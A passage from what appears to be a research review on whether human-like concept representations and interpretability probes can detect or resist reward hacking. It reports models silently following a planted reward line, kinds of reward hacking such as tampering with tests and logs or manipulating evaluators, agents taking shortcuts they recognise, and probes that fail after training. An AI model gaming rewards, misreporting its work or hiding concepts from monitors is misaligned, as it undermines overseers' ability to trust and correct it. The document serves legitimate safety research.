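where z′ is the same activation with a different amount of the concept. They can set its projection along the concept's direction to zero, or replace it with the projection from another example. In the two-entry example, a decision based only on the second entry has no reliance on dishonesty, although a probe can read the dishonesty perfectly. The result is only as good as the direction. A change along the probe's direction, (1, −1), would alter the second entry and wrongly suggest that the decision depended on dishonesty.

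How strongly a concept shows in a model's outputs or activations, called its expression, can vary separately from how much the model relies on that concept. To refuse a request for help with a poisoning, for example, a model has to recognise the harm and use that recognition to decide, without producing any harmful text. Training the model to ignore harm altogether might remove its basis for refusing.

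In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 encoded information that had little effect on its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A sparse autoencoder feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's result, and another for "ends in 91" came from the model's own earlier calculation. An analysis of each feature's contribution to the answer found that the model's own calculation had the stronger effect.

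The most direct way to test whether a model uses a representation is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small reward-hacking experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Without this line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the natural language autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line and edited it to say that even numbers brought a penalty. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change.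 Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, it probably altered something the model used to choose a number, and not just the words it was about to produce.

Such interventions do not always work well. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written poem. The rhyme changed as they intended only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. A failed intervention may mean the model does not use the concept, but it may also mean the researchers changed the wrong layer or reconstructed the activation badly.

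### Five levels of re-testing after training

A reading that passed all these tests may fail after further training. Developers can freeze the reading by keeping either the probe or the model whose activations it reads fixed during training, or they can refit it by estimating the probe or direction again as the model changes. Fel and colleagues check what has happened to a concept by testing the trained model at five levels, each allowing more of the original detector to change.

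| Level | What may change | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same probe | Nothing | The original probe still works on the test examples | The original probe has stopped working, but the concept may still be there |
| 2. New linear probe | The weights | A linear probe can read the concept at this layer | No linear probe found the concept at this layer |
| 3. New nonlinear probe | Also the type of probe | The layer still contains the information | The layer has probably lost the information |
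| 4. Another layer | Also the layer | The information is available elsewhere in the model | The model has probably lost the information, if the tests cover every layer |
| 5. Another model | Also the model | A separate model can recognise the concept in the input or output | The separate model cannot recognise the concept there |

The original probe may still work after the concept's direction changes. In the two-entry example, suppose training changes the effect of dishonesty from adding 2 to the first entry to subtracting 2 from the second. The difference of means has turned by 90 degrees, but the first entry minus the second is still 2 for every dishonest answer. Researchers therefore have to test the probe rather than infer from the angle alone that it has failed.

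If the original probe fails and a new linear probe succeeds, training has changed how the model encodes the concept without removing it. Developers can repair the monitor if they have labelled examples, but these may be hard to get for a kind of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. The choice of examples also limits what a passing result shows. In their reward-hacking experiment, Fel and colleagues re-tested the probes on transcripts from the model before training. This shows whether the trained model still encodes familiar cheating in a form that a probe can read, but a new form of cheating might look different.

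A nonlinear probe can find patterns that no linear probe can. Suppose the honest answers have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the dishonest ones (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. The product of the two entries does separate them, because it is positive for honest answers and negative for dishonest ones. Later layers of a network can do a similar calculation. Fel and colleagues removed the linearly detectable information about the background at one layer of a vision model, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. However, a powerful enough nonlinear probe may compute the concept from other information in the layer, even if the model never does.

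Detecting a concept with a separate model is the least informative test of the original model's internals. The separate model can identify that a CV mentions gender, or that an answer gives instructions for making a poison, whether or not the original model represents either fact. This is useful for monitoring outputs, but it can't show whether the original model relies on the concept to reach its decision.

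Training that appears to remove a concept may only hide it. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In later experiments that penalised signs of cheating, harm and dishonesty, the original probe could likewise fail while a new one still worked.

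### Trust in practice

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the Anthropic interpretability team's shift from trying to fully explain neural networks towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic uses tools that translate activations into text in its production monitoring, as one safeguard among several. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

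Developers increasingly need such tools because they can learn less from what models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

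## The argument that human-like features resist exploitation

The expectation that human-like features reduce reward hacking rests on three premises:

1. A proxy objective fails because it rewards features that merely accompany what the designers want, such as a confident tone in correct answers.
2. A score built only from human concepts leaves fewer wrong ways to score well.
3. Readings of those concepts stay accurate on the outputs that optimisation produces.

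If all three are true, training on such a score should lead to less exploitation than training on an ordinary reward model.

### How optimisation magnifies a small flaw

When developers maximise average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. The number that rescales the probabilities is Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers. To see why this policy is the best, note that for any policy π the developers' objective equals

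β log Z − β × (drift of π from π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and drift is never negative, so the objective is highest when π is π* itself.

Real training falls short of this ideal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with the ideal policy on summarisation and safety tasks. Picking the best of up to 10,000 answers came close to the ideal policy, but DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms gained much less reward for the same drift. The formula therefore shows where optimisation leads, though current training may get there slowly.

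A small example shows how a flawed proxy behaves under this formula. Suppose each answer has a correctness c and a confidence of tone s. Among the starting model's answers, c and s are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). People slightly favoured confident answers, so the reward model's score is r = c + 0.5s. The true value is c − s², so an arrogant or timid tone makes an answer worse. Let t = 1/β be the optimisation pressure.

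The bell curve for c is proportional to exp(−c²/2). The formula multiplies it by exp(tc), and

exp(−c²/2) × exp(tc) = exp(t²/2) × exp(−(c − t)²/2),

which is the same bell curve moved up by t. The mean of c is now t, and by the same calculation the mean of s is 0.5t. The mean proxy score is therefore t + 0.5 × 0.5t = 1.25t. The mean of s² is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 1 + 0.25t², so the mean true value is

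t − 1 − 0.25t².

The proxy score rises as long as the pressure does. The true value peaks at t = 2 and returns to its starting value by t = 4. The table compares this proxy with two other scores developers might train on.

| Pressure t | Mean proxy score, training on c + 0.5s | Mean true value, training on c + 0.5s | Mean true value, training on c alone | Mean true value, training on c + 0.2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
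| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 12.5 | −16 | 9 | 5 |
| 25 | 31.25 | −132.25 | 24 | −1 |

Training on c alone removes the problem, because the mean true value is then t − 1, which keeps rising. But developers can't observe correctness directly and have to rely on a probe's reading of it. Suppose the probe also picks up some confidence, so that its reading is c + 0.2s. Among the starting model's answers, this reading correlates 0.98 with correctness, which most researchers would consider excellent. The mean true value is now t − 1 − 0.04t², which peaks at t = 12.5 and then falls.

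In general, when the reading is c + es, the true value peaks at t = 1/(2e²). Halving the error lets developers apply four times as much pressure before the true value falls, but any remaining error eventually makes it fall. This result depends on the harm from s growing faster than the benefit from c. If the true value were c − s, training on c + 0.5s would give a mean true value of 0.5t, which never falls.

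### Features that accompany the goal

Good evidence shows that some proxies fail in the way the first premise describes. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained a language model on hand-built scores based on named features, and used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. When the hand-built score was the number of words, the stand-in's score improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, even as the word count kept rising. A penalty for repeated phrases made the fall smaller. When the researchers also multiplied the hand-built score by the answer's relevance to the question, the stand-in's score rose reliably. Because the stand-in is a reward model with its own quirks, the experiment shows how to raise that model's score and only indirectly how to produce answers that satisfy people.

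Bhalla and colleagues express the same idea mathematically. If the reward combines several independent concepts, and cᵢ is a classifier's score for concept i, the ideal policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × c₁^(1/β) × c₂^(1/β) × …

Developers meant to reward some of these factors, such as helpfulness, while others only happened to accompany the preferred answers. Dividing out an unwanted factor would remove the incentive to produce it, and several methods for removing accompanying concepts from preference training aim to do this. But real concepts are rarely independent, so dividing out confidence, for example, might also remove some of the reward for being right.

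Much reward hacking does not fit this description. Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds: exaggerating surface features such as length, taking shortcuts such as inventing an argument for a guessed answer, manipulating the evaluator, and tampering with tests, tools or logs. An agent that rewrites its tests breaks the connection between the code and the score, rather than exaggerating something that usually accompanies good code. A score based on concepts would discourage this only if it included a concept such as "tampered with the tests".

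A proxy can also give the wrong weight to something it detects perfectly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can pass through an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards its final goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, staying there can earn the highest average proxy reward. Detecting more accurately whether the agent had reached the instrumental goal would not help.

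### Fewer wrong solutions

Kim and Seo's work also supports the second premise, that a score built from human concepts leaves fewer wrong ways to score well. Their complete score used only answer length, repetition, relevance and the type of question, yet models trained on it did about as well on standard tests as models trained on strong openly available reward models. A person can read such a score and see what it rewards. A similar argument for representational alignment, based partly on an error bound for value learning, is that a model that groups cases as people do should extend what it learns from one case to the cases people would consider similar.

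However, "what the grader approves of" is also a human concept. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical component that learns to predict reward from a chatbot's internal state. The component could learn to value honesty by comparing the chatbot's text with what the chatbot represents as true, but it could equally compare the text with what the chatbot expects the user to believe. Both comparisons are probably already available, because both help predict the user's reply.

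The rules "be honest" and "say what the user believes" make different predictions when the user is mistaken. The user rewards false statements that go unnoticed and gives less reward to true statements that seem wrong. Only "say what the user believes" predicts the reward correctly in these cases, so training favours it. The component imagined in the essay learns from scratch, whereas today's language models start with a great deal of human text, which the essay gives as a likely reason why they mostly behave well. But the example shows that a preference for human concepts is not enough to select the right one.

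Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the distinction precise. They assume that what an evaluator wants is

(how far each feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it),

added up over all the features. The feedback uses the same values, but multiplies them by how far the evaluator believes each feature is present. In an early experiment that they describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had done so when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it positive feedback. They had the right concept, "grasped the ball", and valued it correctly. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could credit the feedback to grasping instead of to the misleading pose.

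A list of concepts can also leave out something important. A long answer to "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?" is worse than a short one, so Kim and Seo's score needed a separate rule for questions with fixed answers. They could add the rule because they had noticed the problem, but in the worked example, a developer who knew nothing about tone would have no reason to measure s.

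Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about, but prove that developers may not need one. A larger set of features is enough if a linear calculation can recover the human ones from it in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest that the internal features of a large model might serve as this larger set, and compare the calculation to a sparse autoencoder. The proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it.

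### Accuracy on optimised outputs

A reading that is accurate before training may become inaccurate during it, because optimisation favours the answers that the reading scores too highly. If a reading overrates an answer by half a point, the ideal policy increases that answer's probability relative to a correctly scored one by an extra factor of e^(0.5/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss of true reward depends on exponential factors of this kind.

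They also prove that averaging more reward models shrinks their independent errors toward zero but does not reduce an error they all share. If a thousand probes each estimate correctness as c + 0.2s, their average is also c + 0.2s. Probes fitted to the same activations and labelled examples seem likely to share errors.

Experiments with graders give some reason for optimism. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert whose time is scarce, and another copy of Qwen3-8B did most of the grading. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. Training on the small grader's scores, with an ordinary grading prompt, produced only 8% of that gain before the expert's scores began to fall.

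Ye and Benton then trained two graders on the same amount of expert feedback and updated them during training. One learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments and recovered the whole gain. The other learned only to predict the expert's scores, and the expert's opinion of the stories began to fall within 200 steps of every update to this grader. Richer information about why an answer is good can therefore make a score more robust, which is roughly what supporters of concept readings hope for.

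The same experiments show that a grader's accuracy can be temporary. Ye and Benton checked whether the grader and the expert preferred the same answers to each prompt, and found that agreement declined during reinforcement learning. They use an approximation to explain why agreement matters. A small step of training improves the true score if the proxy and true scores tend to rise together among the policy's current answers. In the worked example, the covariance between the two scores is 1 − 0.5t. It is positive at the start, reaches zero at t = 2, where the true value peaks, and is negative afterwards. A check before training would show only the positive value.

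*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes tests of reinforcement learning agents on nine combinations of a task and a flawed reward. In most of them, the flawed and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, but agents still exploited the difference. More capable agents generally earned less true reward. In four combinations, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed some level of capability, so the trend in weaker agents would not have predicted the drop.

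### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most optimistic view is that a capable model's concepts will match people's because the structure of the world favours certain concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some simple summaries of the world hold the information needed for prediction, and that many kinds of mind should converge on them.

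Wentworth explains the idea in the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, using the concept "tree". The fact that something is a tree has detectable effects far away, while random noise hides the distant effects of its molecules' exact positions. A network with limited capacity can therefore predict more by representing "tree" than by tracking molecules. If "honest" and "cheating" are natural in the same way, a model's versions of them should agree with people's even on unfamiliar outputs, leaving few errors for optimisation to exploit.

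In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when one observer's concept must translate into another's. They consider two observers who make identical predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. The first observer's variable is guaranteed to be a function of whatever variable the second observer uses if and only if either part alone is enough to determine the first observer's variable.

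This condition is necessary because the second observer could use one of the parts as the hidden variable. It is sufficient because any information that both parts contain must be in a variable that accounts for all of the dependence between them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because either of two distant regions is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one region give no information about the other. The theorem holds approximately when the conditions do.

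Dishonesty is a harder case. Suppose an agent skips a check and then reports that it completed every check. Neither the log of its actions nor the report is enough to show dishonesty, since the agent could have admitted skipping the check or could have done the work it reported. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a translation when the evidence is divided this way. Another division might work, but Wentworth and Lorell note that variables meeting their conditions do not always exist.

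The argument also faces empirical doubts. Today's networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so their shared concepts may reflect the data more than the world. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formalise several of Wentworth's proofs but criticise the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. One of their concerns was the lack of major experiments. In *The Plan*, his update for 2025, Wentworth still proposes to learn about abstraction mainly by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that "kindness" and "helpfulness" may be less natural than "tree", since people's concepts of them may depend partly on how human brains work.

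Even if the hypothesis is true, a model can represent a value without pursuing it. Two chess players can understand "king safety" in the same way while one defends the king and the other attacks it. A model with an accurate concept of cheating may also be better at hiding its cheating. The agents in BAITBENCH often recognised a shortcut and took it anyway.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimates a probability of about 70% that networks trained for prediction will represent human values in a simple form. If they do, he gives only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback will lead a system to use that representation as its goal. This requires feedback that is good enough to point towards human values, but too noisy for the system to discover that it would get more reward by modelling the feedback process. Wentworth puts the chance of the whole route working at about 10%.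 The hypothesis is therefore a much better reason to expect to find human concepts inside a model than to rely on them to prevent reward hacking.

### A direct test

A direct test would vary how closely a model's features match human concepts, keep everything else the same, and measure exploitation as optimization pressure rises. Researchers could retrain copies of one model on human similarity judgments to different degrees. Other copies should get the same amount of retraining on shuffled judgments, because any retraining might change behaviour. All the copies would need to be equally good at the task, or a less capable copy might appear safer only because it was worse at finding shortcuts.

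The researchers would then train every copy on the same flawed score, at several values of β and with several random starting points. They would plot a hidden measure of the true goal against drift and proxy score. If matching human concepts protects a model, the true score should peak later or fall less in the better-matched copies. The tasks should let the models tamper with the tests as well as exaggerate surface features, since matching might protect only against exaggeration.

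To test concept readings, researchers would keep the model the same and vary the accuracy of the reading used in its reward, for example by fitting probes to 50, 500 or 5,000 labelled examples. They would also need to measure each probe's accuracy on the trained policy's outputs, because two probes that are equally accurate on ordinary outputs could fail at very different levels of optimisation pressure.

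No published study appears to have run either experiment in full. Ye and Benton came among the closest, but they varied how a grader learned and measured whether its scores agreed with an expert's, without examining its internal features. Among graders that used written marking criteria, those that agreed more with the expert at the start usually produced larger gains. Graders that received examples of the expert's marking could also reach high initial agreement, but the policy learned to exploit them sooner. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that initial agreement does not reliably predict how long a score will withstand optimisation.

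## A learner that uses human-like similarities to learn values

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, ran part of such a test. They gave simple learning agents different sets of similarities, some closer to people's than others, and measured how well each agent learned which actions people approve of. The agents' rewards were accurate, so the study did not test whether human-like similarities keep an agent from exploiting a flawed score.

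### The task

The agents chose among 50 short descriptions of actions adapted from a dataset of moral scenarios. The actions included stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and the average became the action's score. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

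At each step, the agent picked one of ten randomly selected actions. Its reward was the action's score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers counted a choice as harmful if the action scored below 50. Each agent learned from 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

The agents chose actions by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against repeating good ones. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the action with the highest draw. If it estimates action A at 60 and action B at 50, each with a standard deviation of 10, it will pick B about 24% of the time, which gives it a chance to find out whether B is better. Once experience has narrowed both standard deviations to 2, it will pick B about once in 5,000 choices.

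Each agent had a fixed table of similarities between actions and learned only the actions' values. If the table rates stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar, a penalty for the theft also lowers the agent's estimate of the value of refusing to pay. The researchers hope that a robot penalized for stealing sweets will then avoid more serious harms without trying them first.

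### From similarities to predictions

The paper's theory uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of a new action as a weighted sum of the values of known actions. It treats the similarity between two actions as their covariance, which measures how much their values tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose the agent knows the values y₀ and y₁ of two actions. Each has variance σ², their similarity to each other is c_p, and each has the same similarity c_g to a new action. The weights w₀ and w₁ then have to satisfy

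σ²w₀ + c_p w₁ = c_g and c_p w₀ + σ²w₁ = c_g.

The two equations are symmetrical, so both weights equal c_g / (σ² + c_p), and the prediction is

c_g (y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_p).

Let σ² = 1, c_p = 0.2 and y₀ + y₁ = 2. If people give the new action a similarity of 0.8, the prediction based on their similarities is 1.6 / 1.2, or about 1.33. An agent that gives it a similarity of only 0.4 predicts 0.67. (A similarity of 0.8 is possible here only if the new action's own variance is at least 1.07.)

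If the two known actions were harmful, with values of −1 each, the new action's predicted value would be −1.33 using people's similarities and −0.67 using the weaker ones. Suppose the only alternative to the new action is worth −1. An agent that picks the action with the higher predicted value would avoid the new action in the first case and choose it in the second.

A mistake about how similar the two known actions are to each other affects the prediction less. If the agent sets c_p at 0.6 instead of 0.2, again a mistake of 0.4, it predicts 1.6 / 1.6 = 1, which is off by 0.33 rather than 0.67. The effect is smaller whenever c_g is less than σ² plus the agent's own value for c_p.

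Wynn and colleagues extend the result to any number of known actions by assuming that every known action has variance 1, every pair of known actions has the same similarity c_p, and every known action has the same similarity c_g to every new one. With n known actions, the prediction is c_g times the sum of their values, divided by 1 + (n − 1)c_p. The paper prints a different expression, which does not reduce to the two-action formula when n is 2, but its main conclusion that the error grows in proportion to the mistake in c_g still holds.

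These assumptions are restrictive. If every new action is equally similar to every known one, the agent predicts the same value for all new actions and can't choose between them. The theory also measures error against a prediction based on human similarity judgments, and that prediction may itself be wrong. It therefore shows only that an agent with less human-like similarities will make less human-like predictions. Experiments are needed to test whether those predictions are worse.

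### Synthetic values

In the first experiments, the researchers assigned scores between −3 and 3 to 50 imaginary actions and calculated the similarities from those scores. They then made some agents' similarities less accurate by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recalculating. Each agent ran until it had picked the best available action five times in a row.

The table gives rank correlations between the accuracy of an agent's similarities and its performance, for three learning methods and over 2,300 runs in total.

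| Measure | Support vector regression | Kernel regression | Gaussian process regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Harmful actions taken | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.70 |
| Different actions tried | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.66 |
| Steps needed to learn | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.61 |

Agents with more accurate similarities earned higher rewards, took fewer harmful actions and learned faster. When the similarities fell below a certain accuracy, the agents did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, which uses no similarities and learns about each action separately.

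The design of these experiments favours the hypothesis, because an accurate table of similarities already contains much of what the agent has to learn. Two actions are similar in the table only if their scores are close, so the agent can work out the remaining scores from a few rewards. People's similarity ratings, however, also reflect many things other than morality, such as whether two actions both involve a taxi.

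### Human values

The experiments on human judgments used similarities from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers: 13 from the sentence-transformers collection, Google's USE, Doc2Vec and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The other four were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, and GPT-4o, and the researchers asked each of these to rate how related two actions were on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation between the models' similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 for Doc2Vec to 0.40 for GPT-4, so even the best model was far from human-like.

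Wynn and colleagues ran kernel regression 100 times with each model's similarities. They repeated the experiment with nine other kinds of rating, such as how honest or enjoyable an action is, again counting scores below 50 as bad. The table gives the rank correlations between how closely a model's similarities match people's and how well the agent performs.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
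|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
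| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

The benefit was clearest on new actions, where learners with more human-like similarities earned higher rewards for every value except difficulty. The researchers suggest difficulty is an exception because it depends on a person's own abilities. As the theory predicts, the similarities between known and new actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and reward on new actions was 0.77 when the researchers compared only similarities between known and new actions, and 0.50 when they compared only similarities among known actions.

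The evidence for safer learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while learning. These agents took more actions with scores just below 50 but far fewer with scores near 0, which would explain why their average reward was still higher. Counting bad actions gives both kinds equal weight, so it is a poor measure of harm here.

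The p-values also overstate the evidence. Most are below 0.0001, even for correlations of about 0.13. A comparison of 20 models could not produce such low p-values from correlations that weak, so the tests presumably counted repeated runs of each model as separate evidence. The models also differ in many ways besides their match with people. A further experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers gradually moved each model's similarities towards people's, and performance improved on every measure for every model.

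An agent that used people's own similarity judgments to learn morality did better still, taking about 38 harmful actions in 1,000 steps while learning and 18 when choosing among new actions. An agent that judged similarity only by the length of the descriptions took 594 and 438.

### Larger language models

Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, do the task directly. Each model read a list of past actions and rewards, then picked one of ten numbered actions. A model's match with people had a correlation of only 0.10 with its reward and −0.16 with its harmful actions. There was little room for improvement, since most models averaged less than one harmful action per run. The models had probably learned what people approve of before the task began.

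A later paper, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), trained the language models themselves instead of a small learner on top of fixed similarities. It trained four models on one value at a time, using DPO or example responses, and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's models should behave. Similarities between the models' internal representations of the values predicted these changes with a rank correlation of about 0.45 for the best methods, compared with 0.05 for similarities between written descriptions of the values.

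This supports the idea that training on one case spreads to cases the model represents as similar. However, the study used the model's own similarities and did not test whether more human-like ones lead to better behaviour. If a model's similarities differ from people's, training may spread in ways its developers don't expect. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

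### Why this is not a test of reward hacking

In the main experiments, the reward was the human judgment plus noise that favoured no particular action. The agent could not score well by doing something people disapproved of, and an agent that maximised its reward perfectly would always pick the action people rated highest. The results therefore support the claim that human-like similarities help a learner extend correct feedback to new cases, but they don't show what happens when the feedback is wrong.

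The two-action formula suggests that human-like similarities could make some reward hacking worse. Suppose a coding agent earns +1 for deleting a failing test and +1 for hard-coding the expected answer, although the developers would give each −1. The agent then considers rewriting the grader, which people regard as similar to both. It predicts a reward of 1.33 if it assigns a similarity of 0.8 to each earlier action, but only 0.67 if it assigns 0.4. The agent with more human-like similarities therefore extends the mistake more strongly to a new form of cheating.

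Human-like similarities can help if mistakes in the reward are rare. Suppose hard-coding the answer correctly earns −1, and only deleting the test earns +1 by mistake. The two actions have a similarity of 0.8, the value of each has a prior variance of 1, and the agent expects reward noise with a variance of 1. After one try of each, it estimates the value of deleting the test at 0.17, compared with 0.5 if it treated the actions as unrelated. But after 100 tries of each, the estimate is 0.95, because the agent has seen the mistaken reward so consistently that the similarity barely lowers its estimate.

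One of the study's control experiments comes closer to testing a bad reward. The researchers rewarded agents according to the length of each chosen action's description, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On the actions it learned from, an agent with human-like similarities averaged 70, while an agent with similarities based on length averaged 80. Human-like similarities therefore slowed learning of this arbitrary goal but did not prevent it. On new actions, the agent with human-like similarities averaged 48 and the other averaged 44. The experiment would have been a small test of reward hacking if it had also measured how ethical the chosen actions were.

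### Teaching robots which features matter

Robotics researchers have studied a more realistic kind of flawed objective, in which the robot's reward leaves out something the person cares about. A robot carrying coffee may account for the cup's height above the table but not its distance from a laptop. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng argue that people should first teach the robot which features matter and then how to do the task. Otherwise, the robot may treat a correction as human error because its features can't explain it.

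People can teach a missing feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people move a robot arm from a place where the feature was strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it was weak. A small network learned a score that fell along each path. Twelve people taught three features this way in a simulator, with ten paths for each. Rewards built on these features were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from expert demonstrations alone.

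People can also teach features through similarity judgments. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements at a time and asked which two were most similar. They trained a network to place similar movements close together, then used it to learn each person's preferences. With ten participants, the network's features predicted the true features twice as well as an untrained network's did. Preference learning improved less than in simulation, and some participants struggled when two important features changed at once. In simulation, networks trained on preferences often did worse than an untrained network, possibly because they had learned features that were only correlated with what people wanted.

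A robot can also ask for help with a particular feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a way to find features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, which may mean that the person either didn't care about them or overlooked them. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature before asking for more demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking without an explanation, or after showing the robot's current behaviour, made the learned reward slightly worse.

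*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to change a robot's features after a spoken-style correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system can add a laptop feature, broaden it to all electronics and remove features that no longer matter. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while a system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

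These robots plan their movements to maximise the learned reward, so the experiments test human-taught features under some optimisation pressure. But the researchers chose tasks whose true reward depended on a few features that people could name or demonstrate, such as distance from a laptop, and the robots could not tamper with how those features were measured.

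## Retraining models to match human categories

The simple agents in the previous section used fixed tables of similarities. Researchers can also retrain a network to bring its similarities closer to people's. They have done this with vision models, which then recognised unusual pictures better, and more recently with language models, using moral categories.

### Fitting a transformation to human choices

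The cheapest method leaves the network alone and adjusts its activations afterwards. In their 2022 study of vision models, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each picture's activation x by a matrix W, a table of numbers that stretches some directions, shrinks others and mixes them. The similarity S(i,j) of two pictures is then the dot product of Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ. Given three pictures, the predicted probability that a person finds i and j the most similar pair is

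e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k)).

An algorithm adjusts W to make people's recorded odd-one-out choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in W.

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for green colouring and one for being an animal. A lizard is (2, 1), a leaf is (2, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). The dot products are 4 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog, so the formula gives a 94% chance that the lizard is paired with the leaf. If W halves the first entry and doubles the second, the dot product falls to 1 for lizard and leaf and rises to 4 for lizard and dog, which gives a 94% chance that the lizard is paired with the dog.

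The researchers fitted W to choices about THINGS objects, then tested it on two other collections, which people had arranged on a screen by similarity. W substantially improved the match with people on both, so it had captured something general about how people compare objects. But a linear transformation can only reweight what a network already encodes, so no choice of W could separate the lizard from the leaf if their activations were identical.

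### Robustness in existing vision models

A closer match with people helps safety only if it changes how a model behaves. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 existing vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. It then examined the models' accuracy on three kinds of unusual picture: photographs that most such models get wrong, renditions such as paintings and toys, and black-and-white sketches. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five models, with their match to human judgments measured by linear correlation.

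| Test | Closest match with people | Average match | Lowest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult photographs | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
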